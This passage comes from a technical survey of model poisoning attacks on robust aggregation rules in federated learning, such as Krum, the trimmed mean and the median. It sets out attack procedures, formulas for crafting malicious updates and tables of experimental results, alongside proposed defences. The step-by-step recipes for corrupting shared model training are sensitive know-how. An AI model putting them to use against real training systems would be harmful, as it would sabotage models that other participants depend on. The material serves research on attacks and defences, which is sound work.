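w₁′ = wₜ − λs,  with λ > 0

so that only the scalar λ remains to be found. Written as an update, this is just −λs, a step of equal size in every parameter against the honest direction. They also tried starting from w, the model Krum would have chosen, instead of wₜ, and found that less effective.

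The other simplification is that the remaining f − 1 malicious clients send near-copies of w₁′. Krum scores a model by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which is 78 neighbours when n = 100 and f = 20. For the crafted model, 19 of those neighbours are copies that add almost nothing to the score, so nearly all of it comes from 59 honest models. An honest model has no such copies, so Krum can select the crafted model even when it lies farther from the honest models than they lie from each other.

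With full knowledge, the attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on λ and start there.
2. Run Krum on the honest models together with f copies of w₁′. If Krum doesn't select the crafted model, halve λ and try again. Give up if λ falls below 0.00001.
3. Replace f − 1 of the copies with random vectors within a distance ε of w₁′, because exact copies would be easy to spot. The default ε is 0.01.

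The upper bound comes from the triangle inequality. The crafted model lies √d·λ from wₜ. If D is the largest distance between wₜ and any honest model, then the crafted model is at least √d·λ − D from each of them. Krum selects it only if its score is no higher than S, the lowest score among the honest models when they count only honest neighbours. So, whenever √d·λ exceeds D, selection requires

(n − 2f − 1)(√d·λ − D)² ≤ S

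and rearranging gives

λ ≤ √( S / ((n − 2f − 1)·d) ) + D/√d

Halving λ is quick but imprecise. Suppose the honest models scatter around wₜ with standard deviation σ in each parameter and hardly move on average, as can happen when each client computes its gradient on one small batch. For n = 100 and f = 20, the bound is then about 2.63σ, and Krum would accept any λ up to about 1.28σ. The search tries 2.63σ, then 1.31σ, which is slightly too large, and stops at 0.66σ, about half of the largest value that would have worked. Fang and colleagues describe their approximations as suboptimal but argue that the attack still does substantial damage.

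### The trimmed mean and median version

Attacking the trimmed mean requires no search. All f malicious clients send a value above the highest honest one for each parameter that would otherwise fall, and a value below the lowest honest one for each parameter that would otherwise rise. Fang and colleagues prove that this is optimal for the directed deviation goal within a round. The two clients that sent 0.6 in the earlier ten-client example used this attack.

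As in that example, the damage comes from cutting honest values at the other end, so it makes no difference how far the malicious values lie beyond the honest extreme. The attacker still has a reason to keep them close to the honest range, because values far outside it are more likely to be detected. The implementation draws them at random between the honest extreme and twice that value, or between the extreme and half that value when doubling would lead back into the honest range.

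If the honest values for a parameter are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, 20 malicious clients out of 100 shift the trimmed mean by about 0.42σ, 10 by 0.21σ and 5 by 0.11σ. The attack reverses the update to any parameter whose honest average moves by less than this shift. When clients compute gradients on small batches, σ is large compared with the average movement, so the attack can reverse many updates even though the trimmed mean includes no malicious values.

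The attack uses the same values against the median. With 20 malicious values at one end, the median of all the values is about 0.32σ from the median of the honest values, a slightly smaller shift than for the trimmed mean.

### Replacing true values with estimates

With partial knowledge, the attacker first trains the f captured clients honestly, then uses their models to estimate both s and the honest models. If the average of parameter j across the captured clients' models is above its value in wₜ, the attacker estimates sⱼ as +1, and otherwise as −1.

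For Krum, the attacker then simulates the selection on a small scale, using the f honestly trained models in place of the honest clients' models. The attacker searches for a λ at which Krum selects the crafted model over these f models. If no value down to the threshold works, the attacker adds another copy of the crafted model and searches again, repeating until Krum selects one.

For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker needs to guess where the honest extremes lie. The captured clients supply a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each parameter, and the malicious values come from between three and four standard deviations out:

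- from μⱼ + 3σⱼ to μⱼ + 4σⱼ if the parameter seems likely to fall
- from μⱼ − 4σⱼ to μⱼ − 3σⱼ if it seems likely to rise

If the parameters are normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, a value in this range lies beyond all 80 honest values with probability between 0.898 and 0.998.

Guessing the direction is harder. For a neural network on MNIST under the trimmed mean, the attacker guessed correctly for 72% of the parameters with 50 clients and 76% with 100, compared with 50% for random guessing. A fifth of the clients were malicious in both cases, so the attacker averaged over 10 models in the first and 20 in the second. For the remaining parameters, about a quarter of the total, the attack pushed in the direction they were already moving.

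### The experiments of 2020

The default experiment has 100 clients, 20 of which are malicious and attack in every round. Every client takes one gradient step per round, normally on a batch of 32 examples. The server knows f and sets its rules accordingly, which makes it a stronger defender than most real ones. Fang and colleagues reported averages over 50 runs of each experiment and omitted the variances, which they describe as very small.

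They used four datasets:

- MNIST, with 60,000 training images of digits
- Fashion-MNIST, with as many images of clothing
- CH-MNIST, with 4,000 training images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, in eight classes
- Breast Cancer Wisconsin, with 455 training examples of 30 measurements each

The last two datasets are very small for a federation of this size. On average, a client holds 40 images in the third dataset and fewer than five examples in the fourth. The fourth dataset's test set has only 114 examples, so each error adds almost a percentage point to the error rate.

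They made the data non-IID by dividing the clients into as many groups as there are classes and sending each training example to the group for its label with probability p, which was 0.5 by default. With ten equally common classes, about half of each client's data then belongs to one class, and a p of 0.1 would make the data IID.

Each cell below gives the error rates without an attack, with an attacker who has partial knowledge, and with an attacker who has full knowledge. The neural networks are small convolutional networks, except for a ResNet20 on CH-MNIST.

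| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.14 / 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.29 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.11 / 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.06 / 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.28 / 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 0.16 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.21 / 0.29 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 0.29 / 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.57 / 0.63 |
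| Breast Cancer, neural network | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.18 |

Krum does worst in almost every case. On Fashion-MNIST its error rate reaches 0.90, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because Krum adopts one model while the other two rules combine many. When Krum selects a malicious model, the attacker in effect writes the next global model, whereas the trimmed mean and the median return values from inside the honest range. Krum also loses accuracy without an attack, with an error rate of 0.29 on CH-MNIST against 0.09 for the plain average.

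Against Krum, an attacker with partial knowledge does almost as well as one with full knowledge, because the attacker only needs Krum to select a malicious model. The gap is largest against the trimmed mean with logistic regression, where the error rate is 0.23 with partial knowledge and 0.52 with full knowledge.

Neither the trimmed mean nor the median is consistently safer. The smaller shift calculated for the median agrees with the logistic regression results, but the median does worse on MNIST with a neural network, so the shift in a single round isn't enough to tell which is safer.

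Fang and colleagues also observe that error rates under attack tend to be higher when the inputs have more dimensions. CH-MNIST images have 4,096 pixels and MNIST images have 784. But the CH-MNIST experiments also use far fewer examples per client and a different network, and they don't separate the effects of these differences.

Random noise was much less effective than the crafted models. When the malicious clients drew each parameter from a normal distribution fitted to all clients' models, the error rate rarely rose by more than one or two percentage points, and the largest rise was eight points, on CH-MNIST. The directed deviation attack was hard to notice from the training curve, because the global model's error on the training data kept falling until convergence. A server that rolled back only after a sudden rise in this error would never have done so. The attack still worked when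 the server kept the best saved model instead of the last one.

### What makes the attack stronger or weaker

The attacks do more damage when more clients are malicious, as the calculated shifts suggest. On MNIST, they became effective once more than about 10 to 15% of clients were malicious. Krum was a slight exception to the trend, as its error rate decreased when the share of malicious clients rose from 5% to 10% for logistic regression and from 10% to 15% for the neural network.

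The error rate also rose with the degree of non-IID data, both with and without an attack, except that Krum's error rate under attack fluctuated. When honest models differ more, a malicious model can deviate further without standing out. If all honest models were identical, the attacker could do very little, because the trimmed mean and the median would return the common value whatever a minority sent.

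More local training weakens the attack for a similar reason. When clients take several gradient steps before sending their models to the server, the models become more accurate and less diverse, and the median's error rate under attack falls. The default of one step per round therefore favours the attacker compared with ordinary FedAvg. Even with ten local steps, however, the partial-knowledge attack raised the error rate by more than 30%.

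A larger federation helps the attacker even when the share of malicious clients stays the same, because more compromised clients give a better estimate of the honest direction. Trimming more than f values at each end weakened the partial-knowledge attack, but it slightly raised the error rate when nobody attacked.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong rule

To test an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule, Fang and colleagues built the attack for one rule and ran it on others, with partial knowledge, logistic regression and MNIST:

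| Attack built for | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The trimmed mean attack has no effect on Krum. Its values are three to four standard deviations from the mean in every parameter, so the whole model is very far from the honest ones and Krum discards it. The Krum attack carries over to the other rules, but weakly. Fang and colleagues describe it as transferring well and report relative increases in error rate of 25% and 38%, which correspond to three and five percentage points. The crafted model must stay close enough to the honest ones for Krum to choose it, which also limits how far it can shift the result of a rule that combines many clients' models.

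Some of these numbers differ by one or two points from the earlier results for what appear to be the same settings (0.70 and 0.72 for Krum, 0.25 and 0.23 for the trimmed mean). A gap of that size between two configurations is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, even though each average is taken over 50 runs.

The Krum attack's most consequential transfer was to Bulyan, which uses Krum in its first step. It raised Bulyan's error rate from 0.14 to 0.36 with partial knowledge and 0.38 with full knowledge. These runs met Bulyan's requirement of n ≥ 4f + 3, which means at least 83 clients in total (n) when 20 are malicious (f). Bulyan's second step guards against a huge error in a single parameter, but the crafted model has a moderate error in every parameter.

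### Comparison with data poisoning

Fang and colleagues compared the attack with two kinds of data poisoning. In one, label flipping, malicious clients reverse the order of the labels, so that 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8, and then train normally. Label flipping had little effect on logistic regression but a larger effect on neural networks in a few cases. For example, it raised Krum's error rate on CH-MNIST from 0.29 to 0.43, while the attack's crafted models raised it to 0.73.

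The other method, back-gradient optimisation, was then the state of the art in untargeted data poisoning. It searches for training examples that make the trained model as inaccurate as possible. The search is so slow that Fang and colleagues cut MNIST to 6,000 images. Generating 240 poisoned examples took ten days on one graphics processor. In centralised training, these examples raised the error rate of a logistic regression model from 0.10 to 0.16.

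In federated learning, the attacker can place such examples only on the malicious clients. Fang and colleagues tried putting them all on one client and spreading them over 20, and spreading them did at least as much damage in every case:

| Rule | No attack | Poisoned examples on 20 clients | Crafted models, partial knowledge | Crafted models, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
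| Krum | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The gap is wide even though the data poisoner knew all the clients' training data. But the comparison is uneven, because 240 poisoned examples spread over 20 clients are only 12 each, alongside about 60 honest ones, whereas a data poisoner who controls a client could replace all of its data. Label flipping corrupts the whole local dataset and also did less damage than the crafted models, but it doesn't try to choose the most harmful examples. The experiments therefore show that crafted models beat the data poisoning methods available at the time, but not how strong data poisoning could become.

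### Rejecting models with a validation set

The same paper proposes two defences, both of which need a clean validation set on the server. For each client, the server computes two candidate global models, one from all the clients and one from all except that client. It tests both on the validation set and takes the difference between their results as the client's impact. It then removes the f clients with the worst impact and applies its usual rule to the rest. Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) measures the impact on the error rate, and Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) measures the impact on the loss. The server can also combine the two by removing every client that either would remove.

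Fang and colleagues tested them with partial-knowledge attacks on logistic regression and MNIST, and used 100 random test images as the validation set.

Without an attack, the filters left the error rate unchanged, at 0.14 for Krum, 0.12 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median. Under attack, the error rates were:

| Server's rule | Attack built for | No filter | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
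| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

LFR completely cancels the trimmed mean attack for both the trimmed mean and the median. ERR barely helps the trimmed mean and makes the median worse. One likely reason is that the error rate on 100 images can change only in steps of one percentage point. Leaving out one of 100 clients will often change no predictions, so ERR has nothing to rank the clients by, whereas the loss that LFR uses changes a little every time.

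Both filters fail when the server uses Krum and the attack was built for it. Even their union leaves an error rate of 0.48, probably because the malicious models are near-copies of each other. If the server leaves out the one that Krum selected, Krum can select one of the 19 others, and the global model barely changes. Each malicious client therefore seems to have no impact, although together they determine the result.

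In some results, a filter raises the error rate under attack. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing honest models, so that the remaining malicious ones make up a larger share of the models left.

In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr called these defences "fundamentally broken". In their attack, all malicious clients send an arbitrarily large update. The robust rule discards such updates when it computes the candidate models, so the candidates hardly differ and all clients get nearly the same score. Some of the huge updates then pass the filter. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy by 84.2 points, from 96.1%, when the filter was based on the trimmed mean.

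This result seems to depend on how the server aggregates the updates that pass the filter. One huge update would ruin a plain average. Fang and colleagues, however, apply the robust rule again after filtering, and a trimmed mean that still cuts f values at each end would remove every such update. The argument about equal scores holds in both cases, so the filter adds little against this attack, but the collapse to random guessing seems specific to the version that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested.

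### How the attack has fared since

The attack was much weaker in some other settings. On IID MNIST data, again with full knowledge and 20 malicious clients out of 100, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured a loss of 1.8 points for the trimmed mean and 1.7 for the median, though still 20.5 for Krum. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, the trimmed mean lost 7.2 points and the median 2.7. They conclude that the attack works on the artificial non-IID split that Fang and colleagues designed, but works poorly on IID data and on highly unbalanced data. Their network and training method also differed from those Fang and colleagues used in 2020, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

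They identify two weaknesses in the Krum version. The halving search stops at the first λ that works, even though a larger one might also work, and the attack always pushes along the sign vector s, although other directions do more damage on some datasets. Shejwalkar and colleagues later renamed the attack STAT-OPT, for static optimisation, because the form of its direction is fixed.

A third weakness appears only over many rounds. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) ran the attack with full knowledge against the trimmed mean on MNIST and counted how often the malicious push on a parameter changed sign from one round to the next. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the signs flipped and the model's error rate was high. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% flipped, the pushes largely cancelled each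 other, and the final model was accurate. This makes sense if honest updates near convergence are mostly noise, because an attacker who always opposes them then pushes in a nearly random direction each round. Whether the attack seems to succeed can therefore depend on how long training runs.

The attack still works under conditions close to the original ones. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the same non-IID split at p = 0.5 and 2,000 rounds on MNIST. With full knowledge, the attack raised the error rate of the trimmed mean from 0.06 to 0.27 and that of the median from 0.05 to 0.23. In 2020 the error rates under attack were 0.23 for the trimmed mean and 0.32 for the median, so the damage is comparable, but the trimmed mean now has the higher error rate.

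The 2025 paper also proposes a defence, FoundationFL. The server picks the client update farthest from the extremes, adds one copy of it for every two clients, then applies the trimmed mean or the median to the enlarged set. The copies make the set more uniform, which leaves less room for malicious updates at the extremes. The error rate stayed at 0.05 for both rules under the attack designed for the ordinary trimmed mean and median.

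In a 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues still ranked the attack among the strongest on CIFAR-10. It remains a standard baseline, but it has versions for only a few aggregation rules. *XFED* (2026), which introduces a newer attack, uses the Krum version against Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean version against the plain average, the trimmed mean and the median. It leaves the attack out for all other defences because no version exists for them.

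## Attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates

Other attacks do not have to be adapted to each aggregation rule. They exploit the fact that most robust rules limit the influence of updates that are far from the others. A malicious update is hard to single out if it is no further from the honest mean than honest updates are.

In most of these attacks, all malicious clients send the same vector

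x′ = x̄ + γp

where x̄ is the mean of the honest updates, p is a direction and γ sets how far to go. With partial knowledge, the attacker estimates x̄ from the captured clients.

### A Little Is Enough

Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, in *A Little Is Enough*, shift every parameter j by the same multiple z of its standard deviation σⱼ among the honest clients:

x′ⱼ = x̄ⱼ + zσⱼ

Some later papers subtract zσⱼ instead. In both versions, all parameters move the same way in every round, whatever the gradient is.

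The attacker chooses z so that the malicious value becomes the median. For this, the f malicious clients need s honest ones whose values lie even further out, so that together they form a majority:

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

If the honest values are normally distributed, z is the largest number for which

Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

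For n = 100 and f = 20, the attacker needs s = 31 of the 80 honest values to lie beyond the malicious ones. The other 49 are a fraction 49/80 = 0.6125 of the honest values, which gives z ≈ 0.29. The sorted list then has 49 honest values, 20 malicious values and 31 honest values, so the two middle values are both malicious. For n = 50 and f = 24, the attacker needs only 2 of the 26 honest values to lie beyond the malicious ones, and z ≈ 1.43.

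The first preprint used (n − s)/n instead, which gives 1.75 in the second case. That version counts malicious clients among the possible supporters. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough*, a reviewer restates the condition and divides by the number of honest clients only, as above.

The attack weakens quickly as f falls, because there are fewer malicious clients and each of them also has to stay closer to the mean. For 100 clients and normally distributed honest values, the formula gives:

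| f | Honest supporters needed | z | Shift of the trimmed mean | Shift under the directed deviation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 0.04 | 0.002σ | 0.11σ |
| 10 | 41 | 0.11 | 0.014σ | 0.21σ |
| 20 | 31 | 0.29 | 0.095σ | 0.42σ |

With five malicious clients, the attack effectively sends the honest mean. With 20, it shifts the median by 0.29σ, almost as much as the directed deviation attack (0.32σ), but it shifts the trimmed mean by less than a quarter as much as that attack does.

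A small shift can matter if it always has the same direction. Honest noise in the average of 80 clients' updates is about 0.11σ per round and mostly cancels over time. After 100 rounds it adds up to roughly 1.1σ, while a constant shift of 0.095σ per round adds up to 9.5σ. Training counteracts the shift as the loss rises, so the model should settle about where the average gradient balances it.

The attack works against Krum because honest updates to a large model lie far from their mean and from each other. In a model with d parameters, the malicious update is about σ√(d(1 + z²)) from each honest one, which is less than the σ√(2d) between two honest updates as long as z is below 1. This is because the malicious update is closer to the mean than the honest updates are. As in the directed deviation attack, identical copies lower its score further, so for n = 100 and f = 20, Krum would again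 accept a shift of up to about 1.28σ. The formula's shift of 0.29σ is less than a quarter of that.

### What value of z the experiments used

The original experiments had 51 clients with IID data, 12 of them malicious on MNIST and about 20% on CIFAR-10. For 12 malicious clients the formula gives z ≈ 0.36, but the experiments used z = 1.5 on MNIST and z = 1 on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues explain that they chose 1.5 to stay cautiously below 1.75, but 1.75 was the value for an attacker who controls 24 of 50 clients.

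On CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Under attack, accuracy dropped by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with the plain average. These must be relative losses, since accuracy can't fall 66 points from 59.6%. With Krum, accuracy fell by a third when only 5% of the clients were malicious.

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the malicious updates with all the honest ones. In the MNIST experiment, 24% of the clients shifted their updates by 1.5σ, which moved the average by only 0.36σ. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean. Bulyan's first step keeps 27 of the 51 updates, and if all 12 malicious ones get through, their share rises from 24% to 44%.

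The attack is meant to work with partial knowledge, since the attacker can estimate the mean and the standard deviation from the captured clients' own data. However, a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the submission did not specify whether the captured clients in the experiments could see the other clients' updates.

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, tested several values of z on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and IID data. The clients sent momentum, and a ResNet-20 model reached 88.5% without malicious clients. The formula gives z = 0.25 for this setting. Accuracy under attack, in percent, was:

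| z | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | Geometric median | Centered clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45.4 | 72.7 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 48 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 39.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 47.4 | 50 | 66 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 45.3 | 32.8 | 54 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 47.5 | 45.1 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 52 | 50 |

For the trimmed mean and centered clipping, the formula's value of z makes the attack look much weaker than it can be. In an experiment that stopped at z = 0.25, centered clipping would look like the best of the six defences, but at z = 1 it is no better than several others. Clipping shortens a long malicious push but doesn't change its direction, so the push still accumulates over the rounds.

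Multi-Krum and Bulyan have a sharp threshold instead. Multi-Krum selected every malicious update at z = 1 and none at z = 1.5. This is consistent with the distances above, from which the malicious update should have the lowest Krum score up to z ≈ 1.25 with 25 clients, but not beyond it. All copies of the update have the same score, so they pass or fail together.

The trimmed mean has no such threshold. Özfatura and colleagues found that 63% of malicious values survived the trimming at z = 1, 25% at z = 1.5 and 7.5% at z = 2. Normally distributed honest values would give 63%, 27% and 9%, so the formula's assumption of normality held up well here. Accuracy stayed below 50% even when trimming removed nearly every malicious value, because the rule still cuts honest values at the other end. A larger z can never reduce the shift of the trimmed mean in a single round, so the lower accuracy at z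 = 0.5 than at z = 1 must have another cause, possibly variation between runs.

Özfatura and colleagues' attack keeps z at the formula's value for most parameters and raises it to 1.5 for a small subset. They choose the subset with a network-pruning method, which finds the connections whose removal would harm the network most. Because only a few parameters shift further, the update as a whole stays close to the honest ones. In their IID experiments, the attack reduced accuracy to as low as 15.5%.

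Other researchers have set z by hand. *FedSECA* (2024) uses a value of about 1 because the formula's value was ineffective in a cross-silo setting. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) also uses 1. Two papers can therefore both test "A Little Is Enough" with a fifth of the clients malicious, yet shift the malicious updates by amounts that differ by a factor of three or four.

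### Inner product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, exploit the fact that an aggregate F can be close to the true gradient g and still point the wrong way. Gradient descent makes progress only if

⟨g, F⟩ ≥ 0

on average, and this fails most easily near convergence, where g is short compared with the noise. The malicious clients all send the honest mean, reversed and scaled:

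x′ = −εx̄,  with ε > 0

The best ε depends on the rule. The median needs a large one, because the malicious values must lie beyond the honest ones on the wrong side. If three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. Xie and colleagues prove that when the honest clients have a majority of one, this reversal happens on average if every parameter's gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). For 25 clients with 12 malicious ones, the limit is 0.29σ.

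An attack on Krum needs a small ε, because Krum rejects updates that are far from the others. Suppose honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. Each malicious value has two copies at distance zero and two honest neighbours close by, so its score is 0.024, lower than the 0.030 of the best honest value. Krum therefore picks −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but they scaled it to a large length, which allows Krum to reject it.

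For ε = 0.1, the theorem for Krum requires more than 884 honest clients, but the attack worked in experiments with 14. These experiments used CIFAR-10 and 25 clients, and the attack began partway through training. With 11 malicious clients, Krum failed for ε up to 1 but withstood the attack at ε = 10. With 12 malicious clients, the median failed at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, and training stopped making progress when the malicious clients sent zeros.

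In both cases almost half of the clients were malicious, and the attack is much weaker with fewer. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and ε = 0.1, the plain average is 0.78x̄, which slows training by about a fifth but still points in the right direction. Reversing the plain average would take ε > 4. Özfatura and colleagues also list the need for a large share of malicious clients among the attack's major drawbacks. Against the median with a large ε, the attack does nearly the same thing as the directed deviation attack, since both put all malicious values on the side opposite to the honest mean.

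Papers also write the factor in two ways. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* uses the common form x̄ + γp with p = −x̄ and sets γ = 1.1. This gives x′ = −0.1x̄, the same attack as ε = 0.1 in the original notation.

### Min-max and min-sum

A fixed z or ε may be too small against one aggregation rule and too large against another. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead recompute γ every round as the largest value that meets a stated condition. They designed two attacks for an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule.

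In the min-max attack, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

In the min-sum attack, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update:

Σᵢ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

The search starts from a large γ, then raises it if the current value meets the condition and lowers it otherwise, halving the step each time. Unlike the halving search of the directed deviation attack, it can go back up, so it ends close to the largest γ allowed.

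If all honest clients are equally noisy and the model is large, both conditions allow a shift of about one standard deviation per parameter, because the same distances as before give 1 + γ² ≤ 2, so γ ≤ 1. Setting z = 1 by hand therefore comes close to min-max on IID data, while the formula's 0.29 is much smaller. When some honest clients lie much further out than others, min-max usually allows a larger step than the other condition, because a single distant pair can set its limit.

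The direction p also has to be chosen, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three:

- −x̄/‖x̄‖, straight against the honest mean
- −σ, the vector of standard deviations, as in A Little Is Enough
- −sign(x̄), an equal step in every parameter, as in the directed deviation attack on Krum

The most effective direction varies by dataset. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the attack built for that rule lowered accuracy by 36.8 points with −σ, 16.3 with −sign(x̄) and 14.2 with −x̄/‖x̄‖. The strongest direction was −sign(x̄) on MNIST and −x̄/‖x̄‖ on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes.

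The attacker can find the best direction in advance by simulating a small federation. An attacker who controls 20 clients treats them as honest, adds four simulated malicious clients and tries each direction. The direction that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most damage in the full system. If the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule, they choose the direction that works against the most rules.

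### The version for a known rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can base the condition on γ on that rule. For Krum, γ is the largest value at which Krum still selects a malicious update. For Multi-Krum and Bulyan, all f malicious updates must be selected, which also leaves fewer places for honest ones. The trimmed mean and the median select no clients, so the attacker chooses γ to maximise the distance between x̄ and the aggregate.

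Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attacks with 20% malicious clients and one gradient per client per round. The CIFAR-10 experiments had 50 clients with 1,000 images each, the MNIST experiments had 100 clients and the Purchase experiments had 80. All three used IID data. FEMNIST, the non-IID handwriting dataset, had 3,400 clients, of which 60 took part in each round. The results are averages of three runs.

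These are the points of test accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, when the attacker sees all honest updates:

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Directed deviation | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum | Built for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
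| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The attack built for Krum reduced accuracy to 9.9%, which is random guessing. Against the other rules, the two rule-agnostic attacks did nearly as much damage as the tailored one, so hiding the rule protects the server only a little. Seeing the honest updates also made little difference for most rules. Without them, the tailored attack still lowered accuracy by 43.1 points against Krum and 45.0 against the trimmed mean, though against Bulyan the drop shrank from 45.6 points to 34.6.

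On CIFAR-10, min-max and A Little Is Enough push in the same direction, −σ, so the gap between them comes from the step size. The A Little Is Enough baseline calculated its step size, z, from the number of clients, which gives about 0.25 for 10 malicious clients out of 50. If it had used z = 1, much of min-max's advantage would probably have disappeared.

The comparison with the directed deviation attack is the reverse case. Against the trimmed mean, both attacks move the aggregate equally far in a round once all malicious values are beyond the honest ones, so they differ only in direction. The vector −σ keeps the same signs every round, whereas the directed deviation attack changes sides whenever the estimated gradient changes sign. This can explain the gap on CIFAR-10 but not the one on MNIST, where the tailored attack used −sign(x̄) and still reduced accuracy by 11.0 points, compared with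 1.8 for the directed deviation attack.

The tailored attack also does not always do the most damage. Against the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, it lowered accuracy by 24.3 points, while min-max lowered it by 29.7. The tailored attack moves the aggregate as far as possible in each round, which does not necessarily lower the final accuracy the most. Small differences mean little, though. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, min-max lowered accuracy by 27.8 points with full knowledge and 31.7 with partial knowledge, a difference that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to randomness between runs.

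On FEMNIST, min-max reduced accuracy by 79.5 points with Multi-Krum but only 0.1 with Krum. Clients' handwriting and amounts of data vary so much that the two most distant honest updates are very far apart, which lets the attack move its malicious updates a long way. Krum selects a single update from a dense group, so it never picks one that remote. Multi-Krum averages several updates, and even a few malicious ones can ruin the average.

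On the Purchase dataset, the A Little Is Enough attack raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the small added noise acts as a regulariser. A simpler explanation is that Krum normally selects one client's noisy gradient, and the malicious update, at about 0.28σ from the honest mean, is a better estimate of that mean than any honest client's gradient.

In all of these attacks, the malicious clients push in the same direction, which DnC, the defence from the same paper, is designed to detect. On IID data, DnC limited the accuracy loss from these attacks to at most 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. On FEMNIST, where honest updates point in many directions, min-sum reduced accuracy under DnC by 79.3 points with full knowledge and 11.7 with partial knowledge, a far larger gap than for the rules above.

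### Whether min-max survives longer local training

All of those experiments had clients send a single gradient. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, argue that this makes the attacks look more effective than they are. They trained on Purchase and on EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters. There were 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and 10 took part in each round. Each client went through its data five times before sending its update. Min-max was ineffective, even though the server used the plain average.

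Their explanation starts from the direction −x̄/‖x̄‖, for which the malicious update becomes

x′ = −λx̄,  with λ = γ/‖x̄‖ − 1

On Purchase, λ moved between −1 and 2 during training. When λ was negative, the malicious clients sent a shortened version of the honest update, which helped training. With two malicious clients out of ten, the plain average is (0.8 − 0.2λ)x̄, so even λ = 2 slows training without reversing it. Reversing it would require λ > 4.

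Local training should lower λ. A client with 500 examples and batches of 32 takes about 80 steps in five passes. If the gradient keeps its direction, these steps make the honest mean up to 80 times longer, while independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, about ninefold. The permitted γ depends on the noise, so γ/‖x̄‖ can fall by a factor of nine.

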